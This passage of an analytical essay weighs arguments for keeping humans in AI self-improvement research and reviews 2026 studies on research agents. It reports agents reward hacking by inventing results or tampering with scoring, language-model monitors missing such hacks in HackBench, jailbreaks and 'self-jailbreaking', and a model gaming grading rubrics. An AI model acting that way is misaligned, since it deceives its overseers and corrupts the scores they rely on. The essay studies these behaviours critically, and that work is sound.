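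Weston and Foerster's anxiety has no bearing on whether they are right. Clark's doubt about feasibility matters more, because a preference for collaboration will have little effect if other laboratories automate research anyway. Weston and Foerster address the AI community as a whole and don't propose a way to get competitors to agree.

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune defends working on the technology. Clune co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence and co-wrote *The AI Scientist* with Foerster and others. The undated essay doesn't mention the position paper, so it isn't a direct reply. Clune gives three reasons for his work. Superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, and he expects these benefits to outweigh the risks. Humanity will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be involved. And self-improving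 methods can make AI safer, for example by searching automatically for prompts that make a model misbehave.

Weston and Foerster could accept the last reason, since they also want AI to help find flaws in AI. The claim of inevitability is harder to use against them, because even if someone will build self-improving AI, a safety-minded researcher can still choose to build the version that keeps people involved. Another company in the field may also bring the risky systems sooner, and that has to be weighed against any care its founders take. Clune's case would be stronger if keeping people involved made careful developers fall so far behind that they lost their influence, but the essay doesn't argue this.

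Weston and Foerster cite Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) as a contrasting position. Silver and Sutton start from much the same problem as the self-rewarding paper. They argue that if experts judge an agent's actions in advance, the agent can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate, and its performance hits an "impenetrable ceiling". They propose rewarding agents for the measured consequences of their actions. For example, an agent that helps someone learn Spanish would be rewarded based on exam results rather than a teacher's opinion of the lesson.

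Weston and Foerster object that this leaves little room for cooperation. They quote Silver and Sutton's prediction that agents will "autonomously design and conduct experiments", and their admission that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene, but omit the qualifier "by default" from the admission. Silver and Sutton also give users a role. A user sets a goal such as getting fitter, the system combines signals such as heart rate and sleep into a reward, and the user's feedback corrects the reward over time. Silver and Sutton argue that this could catch a bad goal before it does much harm, but that it does not guarantee alignment.

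The criticism is therefore only partly fair. In Silver and Sutton's plan, people choose goals and report whether they are satisfied, but they aren't colleagues in the research. Silver's later company has gone further and trains agents without any human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's account. Weston's own group had been friendlier to the era of experience a few months before the criticism, when Jin and colleagues called human interaction a "core pillar" of it.

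### Whether people stay useful

The argument from complementary skills will hold only for a limited time. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions", and as it does, people will have less to add.

Suppose a round of research takes ten days, eight for experiments and two for people to study the results and choose the next step. Leaving people out would save a fifth of the time. If AI then cuts the experiments to one day, the round takes three days, and leaving people out would make it three times as fast. As AI speeds up the experiments, the human work takes up a larger share of each round. At that point speed favours autonomy, and safety is the only remaining reason to keep people involved.

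Weston and Foerster answer that people will improve too, because the AI will raise their abilities and knowledge. People would have to improve quickly enough to keep contributing, and the paper offers no evidence that they would. Experiments on human involvement followed only in 2026.

People have a more lasting role in deciding what the research is for, since their preferences remain the standard for whether the result is good for them. They don't have to be better researchers than the AI to do this, but they do have to understand what they are approving, which gets harder as the research moves beyond their abilities. Someone who approves a new training method without following how it works has only a formal role in the decision.

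### Whether greater capability reduces harm

Weston and Foerster argue that many present harms occur because models are not capable enough. Their example is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safety training. They say it works because models don't "understand" that someone is jailbreaking them. A more capable model could recognise the trick, and AI could help researchers find a remedy.

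Some jailbreaks probably do work this way. But a model that recognises a disguised harmful request may still comply if its training rewards obedience more strongly than refusal. Greater capability can also create new weaknesses. For example, a model can follow harmful instructions hidden in a coded message only if it is capable enough to decode the message.

The study that Weston and Foerster cite for this claim, *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), gives it little support. It attributes jailbreaks to conflicts between a model's goals and to safety training that doesn't cover all of the model's abilities, and argues that making models larger won't be enough to solve the problem. Later work also gives the claim little support. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) cites research on "self-jailbreaking", in which models trained further on harmless reasoning tasks can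 reason themselves out of their safety training.

Weston and Foerster say greater capability can reduce harm "if done correctly". The claim is reasonable with that condition, but the outcome depends on whether safety training keeps pace with what the model can do.

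## Tests of human involvement in AI research, 2026

In October 2026, Weston's group at FAIR published experiments on how people and AI can do research together. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues studied autoresearch agents, which carry out AI research tasks from start to finish. The paper has fourteen authors, and Weston is one of four joint last authors. (Its first author is not the Li of the 2023 backtranslation paper.) One of its four studies compares agents' work with and without human direction. The others concern skills that collaboration would need, such as catching agents that cheat and following a user who changes the request.

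### Building benchmarks with and without direction

In the first study, an agent had the open-ended job of building a benchmark for other research agents. It had to decide which ability was worth testing and how to test it, with no score to measure whether it chose well. The agent ran on Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, and wrote ten tasks, each with a reference solution and grading criteria. Muse Spark and a smaller model attempted the tasks, and Muse Spark also reviewed the benchmark for qualities such as correctness and feasibility. The agent had ten rounds to make the tasks harder, starting each round from the hardest version that had passed review.

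The review was necessary because broken or impossible tasks also produce low scores. In one run, the fifth version was the hardest so far but failed on feasibility, so the agent went back to the third.

The researchers varied how much direction they gave. Brief direction was one sentence stating the aim. Detailed direction was a full specification with a chosen set of sources. With these, the agent built Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism, and Graveyard Bench, which tests whether it avoids proposing ideas that scientists have already tried and abandoned. Without direction, it chose its own subject. Two models whose scores the agent never saw also took the tests, and lower scores mean a harder benchmark:

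| | No direction | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Rebuttal Bench | 98.0 | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Graveyard Bench | 98.0 | 90.7 | 84.4 |
| Nemotron (a small Nvidia model), Rebuttal Bench | 80 | 81 | 39.1 |
| Nemotron, Graveyard Bench | 80 | 75.4 | 52 |

Detailed direction produced the hardest benchmark in every row, while a single sentence of direction sometimes made no difference. The effect was smaller for the stronger model. Claude Opus 5 still scored 84.4 on the detailed version of Graveyard Bench, which leaves little room to measure progress.

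The figures for work done without direction all come from one run on a different subject, so some of the gap may reflect the subject or luck. Each benchmark had only ten tasks. Detailed direction came with chosen sources, so the study can't show how much the instructions helped apart from the sources.

SilentTrain Bench allows a cleaner comparison. Its tasks involve repairing code with a bug that makes a model perform worse without causing an error message. After five rounds with detailed direction, Muse Spark still scored above 92, so Li and colleagues split the run in two. In one branch, a person told the agent building the benchmark to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by testing how the code behaved. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best benchmark from that branch and 88.1 on the best from the unguided branch. The agent, subject and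 sources were the same in both, so the guidance probably caused most of the difference, though this was also a single trial.

All these results depend heavily on Muse Spark, which wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and reviewed the benchmarks. The harness confirmed that each reference solution earned at least 90% of the marks, so the tasks were solvable. But Muse Spark was also the main judge of whether they were worth solving, and a model may approve a pointless task that it wrote itself.

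### Finding reward hacking in long transcripts

Agents told to raise a score sometimes reward hack, for example by inventing results or tampering with the scoring. HackBench, the second study, tests whether a language model acting as a monitor can find the steps where this happened.

The dataset consists of 169 transcripts of agents working on machine learning tasks, all of which contain reward hacking. In 41 of them, the agent hacked on its own. In the other 128, a model inserted the hack into a real transcript and adjusted the later output to match. The team did this partly because agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it. A typical transcript has 264 commands and more than a million characters, about as many as two novels. At least half of the transcripts contain only one hacking command.

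The monitor reads the transcript and lists the commands it considers hacks. Precision is the share of listed commands that really are hacks, and recall is the share of the hacks that the monitor listed. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a transcript has four hacking commands and a monitor lists five commands, three of which are among those four. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75, and its F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on a 100-point scale. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.88. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.99, and Muse Spark 1.3, from the same family as the model that reviewed the benchmarks in the first study, averaged 39.03.

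Claude Opus 5 found 73% of the hacking commands in a transcript on average. Its F1 score was lower, at 65, because F1 also falls when a monitor lists innocent commands. If a transcript has one hacking command and the monitor lists it along with one innocent command, F1 is 67. A person checking the work may only need a pointer to roughly the right place. In other ways, the test may overstate how well the monitors do. A model screened the transcripts for natural hacks, so the test leaves out any that it overlooked. And since every transcript contains a hack, the scores don't show how often a monitor would flag an honest agent.

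These errors matter for any method in which models judge models. If a judge misses a hack, the agent gets a high score for it, and training on that score makes hacking more likely. The self-rewarding model of 2024 graded short answers, but judging research requires following hundreds of steps and knowing the task well enough to tell a clever shortcut from a dishonest one.

The results also weaken Weston and Foerster's argument that people who take part in research can see what is happening. Few people will read two novels' worth of commands for every experiment, so most will depend on monitors like these. HackBench includes no human scores, so it can't show whether people with enough time would do better.

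### Practising with simulated users

AutoInteract, the third study, turns ordinary programming problems into conversations in which users leave things out, change their minds and object to the first attempt, as real users do. Developers usually train agents on complete instructions, with an automatic check at the end.

Another company's model, Kimi-K2.6, plays the user, following profiles based on logs of real developers working with coding agents. It has the full problem and the solution but reveals the requirements gradually. For example, it might ask for a program that sorts bookings by date, then add, after receiving the code, that cancelled bookings should go last. The original tests still apply to the final program. The system keeps a conversation if the model to be trained scores at most 40% and a stronger model scores at least 70%, so that the task is hard but possible. Otherwise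 it revises the conversation, up to five times.

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, and compared the results with ordinary training on the same problems. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | Size | Before | Ordinary training | AutoInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, complete instructions | 4B | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
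| | 27B | 60.9 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| Contest problems, gradual instructions | 4B | 23.0 | 36.7 | 43.2 |
| | 27B | 37.2 | 38.0 | 50.6 |
| Software repairs with a simulated user | 4B | 6.0 | 17.0 | 20.6 |
| | 27B | 34.9 | 27.1 | 38.5 |

The larger model did not improve on contest problems when it got complete instructions, but it improved a lot when the instructions came gradually. It seems to have learned to follow a conversation, the skill the method was meant to teach.

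It's less clear that the models became easier to work with. On the software repairs, the larger model's score for how much the user had to correct it rose from 2.91 to 3.44, while ordinary training lowered it to 2.40. The smaller model needed slightly less correction than it did after ordinary training, but much more than before any training. A model that gets further with a task may simply give the user more to correct.

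Both the training and the tests used simulated people instead of real ones. The paper cites earlier findings that models playing users tend to be unusually cooperative and well organised, which is why the team built profiles from real logs. Removing the profiles and the other work on realism made only a modest difference, lowering the smaller model's average across the tests from 34.0 to 32.0. A reliable check mattered most, as in the group's 2024 work. When a language model's judgment replaced the automatic tests in selecting the conversations, the average fell to 25.0.

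A more basic difference from research is that AutoInteract's simulated user already knows the solution, so the agent's job is to find out what the user wants. In research, neither side knows the answer, and a good collaborator may need to persuade the other to drop a bad idea, which AutoInteract doesn't train or test.

### Grading by the standard of experts

The fourth study also examines whether a model can judge quality. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from published papers and had models write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the replacements with the originals and chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. When they scored both versions against a model-written rubric (a list of grading criteria), the replacement scored higher every time.

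If the originals really were better, training on these judgments would make models write worse. This is a serious problem for self-rewarding training, which relies on a model's own grades for this kind of task.

Li and colleagues instead assume that the expert's text is better and search for rubrics that score it higher. One model writes rubrics from a set of instructions, and another revises the instructions wherever the rubrics give the wrong text the higher score. On papers not used in this process, the expert's average score went from 4.2 below the model's to 2.76 above it. The first rubrics rewarded coverage, so a model could score well by squeezing a summary of the whole paper into one section, while the later ones rewarded leaving things out.

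The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the new rubrics, searched for more rubrics that still distinguished its writing from the experts', and trained it again. On a scale where the expert's text scores 10, the model's lowest score across three sets of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 9.6 for paper sections. With one round of training, its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia sections, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9.

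The researchers also compared the trained and untrained models' writing without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's paper sections 16 times out of 18 and its stories 19 times out of 20. This is good evidence of improvement, although they were judging their own method. It doesn't show that the trained model writes as well as an expert, because they didn't compare its writing with an expert's.

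After the first round of training on papers, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the expert level. On the next set of rubrics it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. It had learned to satisfy one set of criteria at the expense of others. The average sentence in its stories similarly grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. A score above the human level can therefore be a sign of reward hacking rather than superhuman work.

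The paper makes a narrower version of the 2024 argument about human feedback, that reward models trained on non-experts' rankings inherit those people's limits. It uses experts' work as a better standard, whereas the 2024 paper used the model itself. This standard also has a limit, because training stops when no rubric can separate the model from the experts. A model that wrote better than the experts would gain nothing from further comparison with them, just as SPIN's models stopped learning once they matched the human answers.

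### Whether collaboration is still faster

According to the FAIR paper, research agents still get their best results when they work with people. The paper's benchmark study supports this for one kind of work, but doesn't report how many hours people spent giving direction, so it can't show that collaboration was faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help. Success varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 79% of checks on training runs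 but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs finished models.

At these success rates, working with an agent can save a lot of time. Ten tasks that would each take a person three hours add up to 30 hours of work. If the agent completes 46% of them, and a person spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures, the person works about 21 hours. At a success rate of 90%, that falls to eight hours, five of them spent checking. As agents improve, checking becomes most of the human work and the obvious thing to cut, but HackBench suggests that models can't reliably take it over.

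For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the AI evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying the company as a whole. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

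Anthropic's researchers were working with AI throughout, so the assessment is evidence that AI-assisted research can move quickly, but it doesn't compare that with research by AI alone. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which suggests that the need for human involvement isn't yet slowing the company much.

The strongest case for autonomy comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI. They had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another, which improves programs against a measurable score. They graded each rewritten agent on data it couldn't see, and kept a rewrite only if the average grade rose. In eight days without human help, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that the company's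 staff had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection.

People, then, don't need to take part in every step of this kind of work. But they had chosen the tasks, the hidden grades and the budget beforehand, and the staff's agent did the rewriting. The underlying language models didn't change. Srikanth and colleagues also put one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting. It found further improvements, but the researchers couldn't establish that it was better at this than the staff's agent. The experiment therefore shows an agent improving, but it doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

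On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% during the run, below the 39% of the staff's agent, even though nothing in the selection targeted it directly. This complicates the safety argument for keeping people involved. Hiding the grades from the agents may have helped, since a trick that raised only the visible score earned them nothing. People made this contribution to safety once, in the design, and did not have to supervise each step.

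Agents do much worse when they have to decide what to investigate. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a study in which agents received the research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up an experiment, but they struggled to choose hypotheses and didn't start again when an approach had clearly failed. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes checking whether a research direction works from choosing which directions are worth checking, and better automatic checks help only with the former.

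The FAIR benchmark study points to a similar conclusion, since the agent could run the whole process but needed people to say in detail what to build. Li and colleagues write that deciding which problems are worth making difficult is a judgment "we do not yet know how to delegate". They expect their results to change as models become more powerful, and propose repeating the test to track this. The study compared detailed human direction with brief direction or none, so it does not show whether the agent needed a person or just better instructions. It would be useful to also test a stronger model writing the detailed specification and choosing the sources.
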